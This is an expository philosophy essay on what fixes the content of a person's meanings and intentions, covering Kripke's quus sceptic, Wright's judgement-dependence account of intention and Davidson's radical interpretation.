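# Who fixes what a person means or intends: the subject's own judgement or an interpreter's

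## The problem: what makes it true that someone means or intends one thing and not another

Philosophers call what a thought, an intention or an utterance is about its *content*. Ruth's intention to resign has a different content from an intention to complain, even if in either case she would begin by asking to see her manager. Words also have content, usually called their meaning. By "plus", for example, Ruth means addition and not subtraction. In everyday life nobody doubts that there are such facts, but it is much harder to say what they consist in. According to one family of philosophical answers, what Ruth means or intends depends, at least in part, on what someone would judge her to mean or intend under good conditions.

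Philosophers who take this line disagree about whose judgement fixes what Ruth intends. Crispin Wright says it is Ruth's own. On a view that many readers find in Donald Davidson, it is the judgement of an interpreter, a second person who works out what Ruth has in mind from what she says and does. Both answers seem odd at first, because one would expect a judgement about an intention to concern something that is already there. A difficulty that Saul Kripke raised in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) makes them seem less odd.

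### Kripke's sceptic

Suppose that Ruth has never added numbers as large as 57. (Everyone has done only finitely many sums, so some such limit exists for everyone; Kripke picks a low one for convenience.) Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have answered 5. He has no quarrel with arithmetic. His suggestion is about her: in the past, he says, she used the plus sign for a different function, "quus", which works like this:

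x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both smaller than 57

x quus y = 5, in every other case

Ruth wants to go on using the sign as she always has. If she always meant quus, then the answer 5 fits her past usage and 125 is a mistake. Kripke grants that this suggestion is wild. But he reasons that if it is false, some fact about Ruth must refute it, and the sceptic asks what that fact is (*Rule-Following and Intentionality*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022).

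The problem also arises for words that have nothing to do with numbers. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, recalls another of Kripke's examples, the word "tabair", which applies to any table that is not at the base of the Eiffel Tower and to any chair that is there. A speaker who has never come across a table there has so far used "table" just as she would have if she had meant tabair.

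The sceptic allows Ruth perfect recall of everything she has ever said, done, thought and felt, unlike the more familiar sceptic, who doubts whether human memory or eyesight is good enough for knowledge. As Wright (1984) reconstructs the strategy in *Kripke's Account of the Argument Against Private Language*, the sceptic imagines Ruth's powers improved until she would certainly know the fact if it existed. If she still cannot produce it, he concludes that it does not exist. The question concerns only what she meant in the past, but tomorrow the same argument will apply to what she means today. Kripke did not endorse any of this in his own voice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* point out that he presented it as Wittgenstein's argument as it had struck him.

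Ruth can't settle the matter by pointing to her past sums, because all of them fit quus. She may protest that she learned a general rule, not a list of sums, and that the rule covers 68 + 57. But the sceptic can then ask what makes it true that she understands the rule one way and not another, just as he asked about the plus sign. Wright shows this with "green" and a rival, "grue", which is true of green things before a certain date and of blue things afterwards. Someone might remember having thought that a thing would never have to change colour for "green" to go on applying to it. That seems to exclude grue, but the sceptic can ask what they meant by "colour".

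A more promising reply appeals to Ruth's dispositions, meaning what she would have answered had anyone asked. In *The Rule-Following Considerations*, Boghossian (1989) says that past use and inner experience indisputably fail, and that Kripke's rejection of dispositions is the controversial step. The later literature supports him. One of several objections from Kripke's sceptic is that Ruth's dispositions are finite. Some numbers are too long for her to take in before she dies, so a version of quus that departs from addition only among those numbers fits her dispositions perfectly. Simon Blackburn answered that finite things can have unlimited dispositions. A glass, for example, is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, though it would decay long before it got there. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Boghossian replied that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri and still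 have the same physical make-up, whereas Ruth could handle the enormous numbers only with something like a brain the size of the universe. What she would do with such a brain doesn't show what she is disposed to do now.

Mistakes are a further and probably worse problem for the dispositional theory. A man who regularly forgets to carry gives 28 for 19 + 19. He is wrong if he means addition, but if his dispositions determine what he means, he means some other function and 28 is the right answer. Jared Warren proposes counting only the answers a person gives in normal situations, when she is not drunk, exhausted or otherwise impaired. The encyclopedia entry doubts that this helps, because a clear-headed person who answers with the sum might still mean some variant of quus and be answering wrongly, and it is hard to see how to exclude this without assuming that she means addition. Kripke also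 held that the dispositional theory is the wrong kind of theory. If Ruth means addition, that implies what she *should* answer to be faithful to her meaning, whereas a disposition implies only what she *will* answer. Philosophers still argue over how much that "should" amounts to. On Boghossian's modest reading, it means that meaningful words have conditions of correct use, but a theory of meaning still has to yield those conditions.

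Wright thinks Kripke decisively refutes the idea that meaning addition is an inner experience with a feel of its own, which Ruth could recall. A feeling has no bearing on what to say about 68 and 57. Even if a special feeling did accompany her use of the plus sign, Ruth would have to remember what the feeling went with, and that is to remember what she meant. Having ruled out every candidate, the sceptic concludes that there is no such thing as meaning anything by any word.

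Scepticism about meaning also extends to thought. Some philosophers, following Paul Grice, think that words get their meaning from the thoughts behind them; others, following Wilfrid Sellars, think that thoughts get their content from language. Boghossian argues that on either view there are facts about what people think only if there are facts about what their words mean, and vice versa, so a sceptic about "plus" must also be a sceptic about Ruth's intention to resign.

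### What an account of intention has to explain

Wright objects that the sceptic imposes an unfair condition. Ruth may cite any fact except one about what she meant, and she has to derive what she meant from the facts she cites. Suppose the same condition applied to perception, and Ruth claims that she saw rain yesterday. She may cite damp ground, weather records, other people's testimony and her present impression of having seen it, but she may not just say that she remembers seeing it. A sceptic can explain all of that evidence without granting that she saw rain, and by the same reasoning it would follow that nobody has ever perceived anything. The condition is fair only if knowledge of what one means always rests on inference from something else, which the sceptic has not shown.

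Ruth might say that she just remembers what she meant. Kripke considered whether meaning something is a state that can't be reduced to anything else, but he found the idea desperate. He couldn't see how a finite state of a finite mind could hold directions for endlessly many cases and be known to its owner without inference. Wright answers that people are already familiar with a state like that, namely intention.

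His example is the intention to prosecute, at the earliest possible date, anyone who trespasses on one's land. Carrying out this intention could require the landowner to act in endlessly many situations. The trespasser may be a poacher, a lost hiker, his own cousin or someone in a balloon, and he need not have thought of any of them when he formed the intention. Still, if the balloonist lands and the landowner remembers his intention, sticks to it and sees what has happened, he must now act to prosecute. An account of intention has to explain how a state that a person can enter in a moment applies to cases he has never thought of.

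An account of what makes it true that the landowner intends one thing and not another also has to explain how he knows what he intends. He can say what he intends without studying his own behaviour, and he would be puzzled if someone asked how he knew. Wright argues that he doesn't infer his intention from his recent thoughts either, because many thoughts pass through his head and he can pick out the ones that express his intention only if he already knows what it is. People also do many routine things intentionally with no accompanying thought. The same point counts against dismissing quus because addition is the simpler hypothesis about Ruth's past sums, since she doesn't work out what she means by comparing hypotheses about herself.

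An account of intention must explain how an intention bears on indefinitely many future situations and how a person knows her own intentions without evidence. Either demand would be manageable without the other. Speaks's lecture notes *Wright on Rule-Following, Response-Dependence, and Self-Knowledge* (2004) place intention between bodily sensations and traits of character, each of which has only one of these features. A person knows about her headache without evidence, but a headache has no implications for what would count as doing the right thing in the future. Courage does bear on indefinitely many future situations, but a brave person has no special authority on whether she is brave, and her friends may know better.

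Wright does not claim that describing the problem solves it, and he allows that the ordinary notion of intention might turn out to be incoherent. He undermines the sceptic's assumption that no state of mind could have both features, but he does not explain how one does.

More than twenty years later Wright (2007), in *Rule-Following Without Reasons*, put the general difficulty about rules as a dilemma. If what a rule requires in a new case is already settled, independently of anything anyone would say about the case, it is baffling how the requirement comes to exist and how people keep track of it. If the requirement instead consists in the community's responses, correctness comes down to a kind of "marching in step", and a whole community can never get its own rule wrong. Wright had earlier looked for a position between the two, on which judgement helps make the facts, but only judgement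 of a suitable kind, which leaves room for error. Whether this is any better depends on what it means for a judgement to make a fact.

### Making it so and detecting it

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love an act if and only if it is pious, but they disagree about why. Socrates thinks the gods love the act because it is pious, while Euthyphro thinks it is pious because the gods love it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* explains that Wright takes this as the model for a whole class of disputes, in which the parties agree that certain judgements and facts always go together but disagree about the "order of determination".

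A hat is fashionable because the people who count in such matters think it is, and there is no deeper fact about the hat that all of them could be missing. Careful people with a good balance will also agree that a stone weighs three kilograms, and they will hardly ever be wrong, but they judge as they do because of what the stone weighs, and it would weigh as much if nobody had ever picked it up. A concept's extension is the set of things it applies to. Wright calls judgements about fashion *extension-determining* because they help to determine what belongs to that set, and judgements about weight *extension-tracking* because they only detect what is so anyway. A subject matter is *judgement-dependent* if judgements about it, made under good conditions, settle at least part of what is true in it.

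The match between judgement and fact has a general form, which philosophers call a biconditional. A thing has the property F if and only if a suitable judge, under good conditions, judges that it does. With x for the thing, S for the judge, C for the conditions and a double arrow for "if and only if", it reads:

x is F ↔ S judges that x is F, under conditions C

For redness, S might be someone with normal eyesight who attends to the object in daylight. Socrates and Euthyphro both accept the formula for piety, so its truth doesn't show which of them is right. Defenders of judgement-dependence therefore require more than that the formula is true.

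They require that the biconditional be knowable *a priori*, which here means by reflection on the concept F alone. Hossein Khani's *Intention and Judgment-Dependence* builds this into the definition, and Speaks's notes give an argument for it. If only experience could show that the biconditional holds, we could conceive of it failing. Something might be F although the best-placed judges could not tell, or they might all judge that it was F when it was not. But to conceive of that is to think of whether something is F as beyond the judges' control. The stone's weight is like this, since nothing in the concept of weight rules out a balance that misleads all its careful users. Another argument runs in the opposite direction. A statement about a thing and a statement about someone's opinion of it do not logically imply each other. If reflection alone still shows that they go together, something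 must explain this, and the obvious candidate is that the concept itself ties the facts to the opinions.

However, a priori knowledge is not sufficient. Consider the claim that the stone weighs three kilograms if and only if S judges that it does under conditions in which S gets weights right. We can know this a priori, but the stone's weight is still independent of S. The stated conditions must therefore include more than "whatever it takes to be right".

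### Whose judgement

Whether Ruth intends to resign may depend on her own judgement. Hossein Khani calls an account *first-personal* if the subject's own judgements at least partly determine the content of her states of mind. On Wright's account, the standard example, Ruth intends to resign if and only if she judges that she does, provided she has the necessary concepts, attends to the question and is not deceiving herself. This would explain how she can know her intention without evidence, since there is no prior fact about her intention for her judgement to detect. It is less clear how the account can allow for people being wrong about themselves.

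On a *third-personal* account, Ruth intends to resign if and only if an interpreter, under ideal conditions, would judge that she does. This makes her mind accessible to other people from the start, but the account must then explain how she knows it herself without effort. Alex Byrne, Bill Child and others attribute the view to Davidson and Daniel Dennett. Davidson wrote that what a fully informed interpreter could know about a speaker's meaning "is all there is to learn", and he studied how such an interpreter might work out a stranger's meanings and beliefs together from scratch. Hossein Khani thinks this reading is mistaken and that Davidson's position is much closer to Wright's.

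Another possibility is that nobody's judgement settles what a person means or intends. People who identify meaning with dispositions take this view. The position that Kripke worked out on Wittgenstein's behalf also implies it, but because there is no fact for a judgement to settle. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, members of a speech community may still say that Ruth means addition if her answers agree with theirs in enough cases. Wright thinks this position is unstable, because whether a statement is true depends partly on what it means, and if there are no facts about meaning, it is hard to see how there could be facts about truth. Boghossian thinks there are facts about content, and that they are independent of anyone's judgement and can't be reduced to facts of another kind. Wright complained that a similar view of Colin McGinn's was "philosophical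 stone-kicking" because it asserts that the facts exist without explaining how anyone could know, so easily and without evidence, a fact that already covers the balloonist.

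## Wright: the subject's own best judgement settles what she intends

Wright thinks he can do more than assert that facts about content exist. He holds that people know their own intentions so easily because their judgements help make those intentions what they are. He developed the idea in papers from between 1987 and 1989, including *On Making Up One's Mind*, and returned to it in *Truth and Objectivity* (1992) and *Rails to Infinity* (2001), a collection of his essays on Wittgenstein.

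Suppose that Ruth, after a bad month at work, asks herself whether she really intends to resign or has only been enjoying the thought of it, and concludes that she does intend to. On Wright's account, her conclusion makes it true that she intends to resign, provided she reached it under good conditions and nothing comes to light against it. On most people's picture of the mind, she has instead looked inward and found an intention that was already there.

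Wright restricts this claim to Ruth's *best* judgement, which she forms under what he calls the C-conditions. If whatever seemed right to her were right, she could never be mistaken, and it would be empty to call her judgement correct. She must have the relevant concepts, so that she can tell resigning from taking unpaid leave and an intention from a hope. She can have these concepts without knowing which intentions she has, just as a person can have the concept of red without knowing the colour of the car outside. She must also attend to the question, rather than answer it absent-mindedly while she cooks, and she must not be deceiving herself.

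### The provisional equation

Wright states the connection between judgement and intention in a formula that he calls the provisional equation. With S for the subject, X for something she might do, and a single arrow for "if … then", it reads:

C-conditions hold → (S intends to do X ↔ S judges that she intends to do X)

Here the conditions come before the whole biconditional, whereas in the simpler biconditional for piety or redness they are on the right-hand side with the judgement. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wright put them there because of a problem Mark Johnston raised, which is that setting up good conditions for judging a thing sometimes changes the thing.

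Imagine a red chameleon on a green carpet in a dark room. Nobody can judge its colour in the dark, so someone switches on the light, and the chameleon turns green. If the conditions belonged to the right-hand side, the formula for this case would be:

The chameleon is red ↔ (if the light is good, S judges that the chameleon is red)

While the room is dark, the left-hand side is true and the right-hand side is false, because in good light S would judge that the chameleon is green. The formula fails, although the story gives no reason to think that colours are independent of judgement. It also fails with "green" in place of "red", because in the dark the chameleon is not green, yet S would judge it green if the light came on. Putting the conditions in front solves the problem, because the equation then applies only once the light is on, and by then the chameleon is green and S judges that it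 is.

Considering what one intends can change it at least as easily as looking at a chameleon can change its colour. Suppose that on Saturday Ruth has not thought of resigning, but would immediately decide to if she considered the question. A formula with the conditions on the right would imply that on Saturday she already intends to resign, but the provisional equation would not.

However, as Hossein Khani notes, the equation leaves open how intention and judgement are related when the C-conditions don't hold. On Monday night Ruth is asleep and attending to nothing. She presumably still intends to resign, but the equation alone doesn't explain what makes this true. We could naturally add that an intention lasts until its owner drops it or carries it out, but needing this addition means that best judgement settles only part of the truth about what people intend.

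### Four tests, with colour and shape as trial cases

The provisional equation could be true either because Ruth's judgements determine her intentions or because they track them very well. Wright proposes four tests to decide between these explanations, and he tries them on colour and shape. Philosophers have traditionally held that colour depends on observers and that shape does not, so a method that failed to separate the two would be of little use on harder cases.

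For colour, the conditions concern both the object and the observer. The surface must be in full view, fairly still and not too far away, in light like that found outdoors, away from shadow, at noon on a cloudy summer's day. The observer must know which object is in question, look at it attentively, have normal eyesight and a clear head, and understand the colour word. She must also have no doubt that all these conditions are met. The provisional equation for red is that, under these conditions, a thing is red if and only if she judges that it is.

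Colour passes Wright's a priori test. Ruth has to look at a book to find out whether it is red, but she can know without examining any that attentive people with normal eyesight will judge red things to be red in good light, even if she has never put this into words. Philip Pettit points out that theorists devise such equations to describe a practice that ordinary speakers learn from examples and corrections.

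Wright's substantiality test rules out conditions defined as "whatever it takes to be right", which is why he chooses normal light over ideal light. Ideal light might turn out to be just the light in which people get colours right, whereas anyone can check whether it is noon and cloudy. His independence test requires that the conditions be stated without assuming any fact about the object's colour. Otherwise, something other than the observer's judgement would already have settled that fact. The conditions on light and eyesight pass because they are the same whatever colour the object has.

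An equation could pass these three tests and still not show that judgement makes the facts. Wright's example is pain. If Ruth has the concepts she needs to think about pain, then she is in pain if and only if she judges that she is. One can know this by reflection, the condition is substantial, and it presupposes nothing about whether she is in pain now. But a pain has a feel of its own, and Ruth's direct awareness of that feel is enough to explain why her judgement follows the pain correctly. Wright therefore adds what he calls the extremal condition, which requires that there be no better explanation of why the equation passes the other tests than that best judgement determines the facts.

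He thinks colour passes this test as well. That is probably the least secure step in his treatment of colour, because somebody who identifies redness with a way of reflecting light will say that human eyes are simply good at detecting it. But they must then explain why nobody needed an experiment to establish the equation. Wright's conclusion also doesn't make colour a matter of whim, because the judgements that count are those of observers and in conditions that are in fact normal. If everyone became colour-blind tomorrow, grass could stay green, because people with their present eyesight would still judge it green.

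Shape is different. An observer can judge an object's colour at a glance, but to judge whether it is pear-shaped she has to look from several positions, since even a square surface looks like a trapezium from many angles. This takes time, and the object might change shape while she walks round it. Her judgement will be reliable only on the further condition that its shape stays the same. But this condition presupposes that the object has a particular shape throughout, before she has reached her verdict, so the equation for shape fails the independence test.

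Wright considers a way out. Several people could look at the object at the same moment from different places and pool their opinions, in which case nobody would have to assume that its shape was stable. He argues that shape then fails the a priori test, because people also measure shapes, and where the tape measure and the eye disagree, the tape measure wins. Take the word "square" in a rough sense. The equation would be:

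Good viewing conditions hold → (S judges that x is roughly square ↔ x is roughly square)

To be roughly square, however, is to have four sides that would turn out roughly equal, and four angles that would turn out roughly right angles, if someone measured them correctly. Putting this definition in place of "x is roughly square" gives:

Good viewing conditions hold → (S judges that x is roughly square ↔ correct measurement of x would give roughly equal sides and roughly right angles)

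People learned from experience that careful looking and careful measuring agree. This is a fact about human eyesight and the world, and nobody can know it by reflecting on the concept of a square. Wright calls it a "deep fact of experience" and concludes from it that judgements of shape track facts that hold independently of those judgements.

The tests also exclude morality, which many philosophers would like to treat as judgement-dependent. In a 1988 paper, Wright considers the claim that a remark of Jones's was culpably insensitive. To judge this, someone must know Jones's motives and the foreseeable effects of his remark, but she must also be morally suitable, which means roughly that she has sound principles or the right sentiments. Whether she has them is itself a moral question, so the conditions presuppose some of the moral truths that her judgement was supposed to settle, and they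 come close to guaranteeing that she is right.

### Self-deception as something one may presume absent

Intention seems at first to fit Wright's account as well as colour does. Anyone who understands what an intention is can see that a person who attends to the question, and isn't deceiving herself, intends what she judges she intends. Ruth's concepts and attentiveness can be described without mentioning whether she intends to resign, but it is harder to describe her lack of self-deception that way.

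Wright uses the term "self-deception" broadly. Hossein Khani's *Intention, Judgement-Dependence and Self-Deception* describes the range of Wright's cases. A man may be unable to bring to mind the intentions that really guide some of what he does. Another may persuade himself that he has formed an intention, usually an admirable one that would be hard to carry out, when he has not. In other cases the cause may be physiological, perhaps a drug. Wright extends the term to any motivated condition that might lead someone into ignorance or error about her intentions. On that definition, requiring that Ruth is not self-deceived is very nearly the same as requiring that she is not wrong, and the substantiality test excludes clauses of this kind.

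Other sources of error are less troublesome than self-deception. A doctor can establish that Ruth is sober and has no brain damage without knowing anything about her plans. But it is hard to see how anyone could establish that she isn't deceiving herself about resigning without considering whether she intends to resign. Someone might still try to define self-deception in other terms, but Wright, as Speaks observes in his notes, does not.

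Wright can't just delete the requirement either, even though it makes the equation trivial. Without it, the equation would imply that every attentive person with the right concepts is correct about her intentions, which is false because some of these people are deceiving themselves.

Wright's solution depends on how people ordinarily treat each other's statements of intention. When Ruth tells a friend that she intends to resign, the friend doesn't first check that she is free of self-deception. He may assume that she is unless he has definite evidence that she isn't. Wright calls this a positive presumption, and he takes it to belong to the concept of intention, so that nobody needs a survey of human honesty to be entitled to it. He then reasons as follows. Suppose we are justified a priori, in the absence of contrary evidence, in holding that the requirement is met. Then we are equally justified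 in believing what remains of the equation when we delete it:

S has the concepts and attends to the question → (S intends to do X ↔ S judges that she intends to do X)

We may believe this of Ruth, and of anyone else against whom we have no evidence, but we may not believe that it holds for everybody. Similarly, a court may accept the word of each witness it has no reason to doubt, while knowing that some witnesses lie. Speaks points out in his notes that this is much weaker than the original claim. Wright began with an equation that one could know to be true by reflection, but ends with one that is a priori *credible*, meaning that it is reasonable to believe of each particular person before any evidence comes in.

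But even this weaker result needs an explanation, and Wright rests the extremal test on it. If intending to resign and believing that one intends to resign were quite separate, the sensible default would be to withhold belief until Ruth had proved reliable, as people do with a new thermometer or a stranger's tips on horses. The explanation that worked for pain doesn't account for why people believe her before checking, since an intention has no feel of its own by which she could recognise it. Wright proposes that, because of how the concept of intention works, Ruth's opinions about her intentions determine what they are, provided she is attentive and has the right concepts. That would explain their trust.

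An opponent could reply that people earn this credit through long experience of one another, rather than receiving it in advance. Most people do roughly what they say they will do, and nobody remembers learning to trust statements of intention because everyone learned it in childhood. Speaks's notes raise a related possibility, that a person might have a reliable mechanism for forming beliefs about her own mind although introspection gives her no access to it. Wright needs the presumption to be a priori, and he argues for this mainly by appealing to how the concept works. I find this plausible, but his argument depends on it more than its brief statement suggests.

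The subject's determination of what she intends is *defeasible*, which means that evidence of self-deception can overturn it. Similarly, signing a contract creates an obligation rather than detecting an existing one, but the obligation lapses if it emerges that the signatory was forced to sign at gunpoint. When a person's view of her own intentions is coherent and fits what she does, Wright says, "there is nothing else that makes it true that the intention is indeed possessed".

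In the ordinary case, Ruth knows what resigning is and what an intention is. On Sunday evening she attends to the question and judges that she intends to resign, and neither she nor anyone who knows her has any reason to think she is fooling herself. By the restricted equation, she intends to resign. On Monday she drafts her letter and asks a friend about vacancies, which fits her judgement. Had she signed up for a three-year training scheme at the firm without hesitating, her friend would have had evidence against her judgement. People find such evidence by comparing what she says with what she does, so Wright's account also requires others to be able to interpret her, but her judgement still settles the matter when no conflict appears.

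### Miller's objection

In articles published in 2007 and 2009, Alexander Miller used this defence against Wright. Wright's method assumes that colour is judgement-dependent and shape is not. Miller argues that the reasoning used to defend the judgement-dependence of intention would also make shape judgement-dependent. If so, either Wright's tests or the defence is faulty.

The equation for shape violated independence because it required the object to keep its shape while the observer walks round it. But people assume by default that a table has not changed shape in the last half-minute, and they would want evidence before doubting it. If a default assumption entitles Wright to delete the clause about self-deception, it should also entitle us to delete the clause about stability. The remaining claim about careful observers and pear-shaped objects looks reasonable to believe in each case,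 and it no longer contains the condition that violated independence.

Wright could point out that shape also failed the a priori test, because of measurement. But his critic can give the same reply as before, since people also take it for granted that what looks square from every side will measure roughly square. The dispute then depends on where these assumptions come from. Wright holds that people learned from experience that eye and ruler agree, in which case the corresponding presumption isn't a priori and the parallel fails. People also seem to have learned from experience that tables keep their shape, since we can imagine a world of jelly in which nothing keeps its shape for long but things still have shapes from moment to moment.

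It is harder to imagine people who are wrong about nearly all their intentions. If what they said they were going to do bore no relation to what they did, we would doubt that they were rational enough to have intentions at all. This difference gives Wright some reason to treat the presumption against self-deception as part of the concept of intention, and the presumption that objects are stable as ordinary knowledge of the world. The defence is only partial, because even if people cannot be wrong about most of their intentions, it does not follow that their judgements determine any of them. Perhaps a creature must be good at detecting its intentions in order to have them. Miller's objection therefore brings the dispute back to the extremal test. Wright needs to show that the 'judgements determine intentions' view explains the presumption better than any rival does, and this is the weakest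 part of his argument.

### What the account would explain

Philosophers used to think the hard problem was how we know other people's minds. Wright (1998), in *Self-knowledge*, remarks that attempts to solve it made our knowledge of our own minds look puzzling too. Wright (2000), in *Self‐Knowledge*, asks why a person's impressions of her own mental states are groundless and authoritative, and why those states are transparent to her. If Ruth says she intends to resign, her statement is *groundless* in that it would be out of place to ask for her evidence, and *authoritative* in that other people normally take her word for it. Her intention is *transparent* to her in that there would be something absurd in her saying she had no idea whether she intended to resign.

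The Cartesian explanation of these features is that each person can observe her own mind and nobody else can. But an observer can usually say how she found something out. On Wright's account Ruth has nothing to observe, because when she judges under the C-conditions that she intends to resign, her judgement helps to make it true. Her friend can't come to know it in the same way, because his judgement about her has no such effect. The account also implies that her authority is limited, since her judgement determines the facts only defeasibly. This fits Wright's distinction between headaches, about which a person's word is close to final, and intentions and hopes, about which her authority is weaker.

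None of this tells us what an intention is in other terms. "Intends" stands on both sides of the biconditional, because what Ruth judges is precisely that she *intends* to resign. Hossein Khani brings out the point by contrasting Wright's equation with a reductive one:

C-conditions hold → (S intends to do X ↔ S judges that doing X is pleasant)

This would also be a first-personal account, since the judgement is S's own, but it would explain intending in terms of something else. It would also be false, as Ruth's intention to go to the dentist shows. Wright does not attempt such an explanation. He wants to know how facts about intention are related to judgements about intention, so he can use the concept of intention freely.

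The concept of intention can appear on the right without breaking the rule about independence, because the rule excludes only facts about whether the concept applies in the particular case. Ruth must have the concept to judge that she intends to resign, and a concept applies to some cases and not to others. But she can grasp it without anything having already settled whether she intends, tonight, to resign.

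Wright extends this account to answer Kripke's sceptic, because he thinks meaning something by a word resembles intending in the relevant ways. By default, Ruth means addition by "plus" if she judges, attentively and with the right concepts, that she means addition. Her later behaviour can defeat this judgement. If she answered 5 to the sceptic's sum and insisted that she was carrying on as before, others would begin to doubt that she had ever meant addition. Her past and future use therefore bears on what she means, though she doesn't have to work out her meaning from it.

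Wright had already rejected the sceptic's restriction on the facts that Ruth may cite, but he still lacked an explanation of how a state of mind could cover cases its owner had never considered and yet be known to her without inference. He can now answer that the landowner's intention covers the balloonist because the landowner judged that he intended to prosecute *anyone* who trespassed, and that the landowner knows this about himself because his own judgement, by default, makes it so. The obvious sceptical response, which Boghossian and Johnston each press in their own way, is to ask what gives the judgement its content.

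The account was not designed to explain how a person can tell what a rule requires of her now. Wright (2012), in *Replies Part I*, separates this question from that of which rule she is following, which is the one Kripke's sceptic raises. Suppose the second question is settled, and a chess player knows the rule for castling. To apply it, she must reason from the rule and the position on the board to the conclusion that she may castle. If all reasoning consists in following rules of inference, she must also apply one of those rules, which takes further reasoning, and so on without end. Ruth would face the same difficulty with an intention to resign on the last day of the month. Her judgement may settle that she intends this, but on the 31st she still has to reason from that intention to handing in the letter. Wright suspects that some steps in reasoning are simply things that rational people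 do without consulting a rule.

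## Davidson: meaning and belief as what an interpreter could find out

Other people matter mainly as critics in Wright's account, objecting when what Ruth says about herself doesn't fit what she does. The American philosopher Donald Davidson gives them the central role. To understand what it is for words to mean something, he asked what someone would have to find out to understand a stranger whose language nobody had ever translated. He called this task radical interpretation, in a 1973 paper of that name.

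The idea came from his mentor W. V. O. Quine, who had imagined a linguist in the jungle compiling a translation manual for an unknown language. Davidson thought the same problem arises between speakers of the same language. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* quotes the 1973 paper's description of interpretation as "domestic as well as foreign". Ruth's manager also has to work out what she means from her words and her circumstances, although he has far more evidence than the linguist.

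### From sounds to truth conditions

In Davidson's example, a man named Kurt says "Es regnet". Anyone who knows German will understand that he has said it is raining. The radical interpreter knows no German, so she can't ask Kurt what he meant. She also can't start from his beliefs and intentions, because she can't find out in any detail what they are without understanding him. She has to work from what he says and does and from what is going on around him.

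Davidson allows her one more piece of information: she can tell which sentences Kurt *holds true*, or accepts as true. A tourist can often see that two people at a bus stop agree about something without understanding a word they say. Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, finds this puzzling because accepting a sentence is already a state of mind, and Davidson wanted to show how people can recover meanings and beliefs from facts that anyone can observe. Strictly, then, the interpreter ought to begin with only sounds, movements and surroundings. Davidson's defence was that holding true is a single attitude that a speaker can take to any sentence, so knowing that Kurt has it doesn't tell the interpreter what he means or believes. She therefore assumes little at the start, though what she assumes is still a fact about Kurt's mind.

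The interpreter is looking for a theory that gives the conditions under which each of Kurt's sentences would be true. Davidson took the form of this theory from Alfred Tarski, a logician who had shown how to define truth for formal languages. For every sentence s of a language L, a theory in Tarski's style implies a statement of the following kind, which philosophers call a T-sentence:

s is true in L ↔ p

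Tarski required that in each T-sentence, "s is true if and only if p", the sentence replacing p should translate the sentence that s names. The radical interpreter can't check this, because she doesn't yet have a translation. Davidson therefore reversed the order of explanation by taking truth as already understood and using it to explain meaning. He required only that the T-sentences be true and that the theory as a whole fit the evidence about the speakers.

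Suppose that the interpreter makes this observation:

Kurt holds "Es regnet" true on Saturday at noon, and it is raining near Kurt on Saturday at noon.

One observation proves little, so she watches Kurt and his neighbours in other weather. If the pattern continues, she generalises. For any speaker x of Kurt's language, and any time t:

x holds "Es regnet" true at t ↔ it is raining near x at t

This is still only a claim about when people accept a sentence. She treats it as support for a claim about when the sentence is true:

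"Es regnet", said by x at t, is true ↔ it is raining near x at t

The T-sentence mentions the speaker and the time because the same words, such as "It is raining", can be true on Saturday and false on Sunday.

A rival interpreter might suggest that "Es regnet" is true if and only if the sky is cloudy. Saturday's observation fits this hypothesis equally well, since there were clouds overhead. But a cloudy, dry afternoon can distinguish the two hypotheses. If Kurt looks up at the clouds and rejects "Es regnet", the rival has to say that Kurt failed to notice them. That explanation could be accepted once. But if all of Kurt's neighbours do the same on every such afternoon, the rival has to say that nobody in the village notices clouds, and it is much more reasonable to conclude that the rival has misunderstood the sentence.

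More weather-watching doesn't help against other rivals. Snow is white and grass is green, so both of these statements are true:

"Schnee ist weiss" is true ↔ snow is white

"Schnee ist weiss" is true ↔ grass is green

The second statement would not tell the interpreter what Kurt is saying. She can exclude it because she needs a theory of his whole language. Kurt can form indefinitely many sentences from a limited vocabulary, so her theory must have a limited number of axioms about words and rules for combining them. One axiom might state that "Schnee" refers to snow, and another that white things satisfy "ist weiss". To derive the second statement she would need odd axioms, perhaps one on which "Schnee" refers to grass. She would have to apply the same axioms to every other sentence, and she could not make sense of Kurt when he points to a snowdrift and says "Das ist Schnee". T-sentences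 must also hold as laws and not by coincidence. If snow were grey, "Schnee ist weiss" would be false in Kurt's language even if grass were still green.

Davidson also suggested an order for the interpreter's work. She first looks for sentences that people accept or reject whatever happens, since these are a clue to the logical structure of the language. She then turns to sentences like "Es regnet", which people accept at some times and not at others, and finally to sentences on which speakers disagree. She treats words and what they refer to only as parts of a theory that she tests against whole sentences. Smith remarks in *First-Person Constraints on Meaning* that the speaker's language, conceived in this way, is the product of radical interpretation and not its object.

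### Solving for belief and meaning together

Kurt holds "Es regnet" true partly because of what it means and partly because of what he believes about the weather. Davidson called holding a sentence true a "vector of two forces". If Kurt sees water running down the window on a dry day and says "Es regnet", he may mean that it is raining, having been misled by a leaking gutter. Or he may mean only that water is running down the glass, in which case he is right. If the interpreter knew either what he meant or what he believed, she could work out the other. But she knows neither, and the only evidence she has depends on both.

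She starts by assuming that Kurt reasons more or less logically and believes roughly what she would believe in his place, especially about things in plain view. Philosophers call this assumption the principle of charity. When it is raining on both of them, she takes him to believe that it is raining, and she can then form a hypothesis about what his words mean. If the hypothesis doesn't fit other things he says later, she revises either the hypothesis or her view of what he believes.

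The name is misleading, because the interpreter isn't doing Kurt a favour. The entry on Davidson explains that he thought meeting norms of rationality is a condition for speaking a language and having thoughts, so where an interpreter can't find enough consistency, there is nothing to interpret. She doesn't have to agree with Kurt about everything. If she can see the gutter and he can't, she should suppose that he has made the mistake she would have made from where he is standing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes her aim as making as much sense of him as possible, which sometimes means attributing a false belief to him.

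Charity also helps with a case that troubled the dispositional theory, the man who regularly forgets to carry and gives 28 for 19 + 19. An interpreter would notice that he counts 38 coins when someone gives him two piles of 19, and that he looks embarrassed when he compares the count with his answer. She makes better sense of him by supposing that he means addition and has slipped up than that he has mastered some peculiar function.

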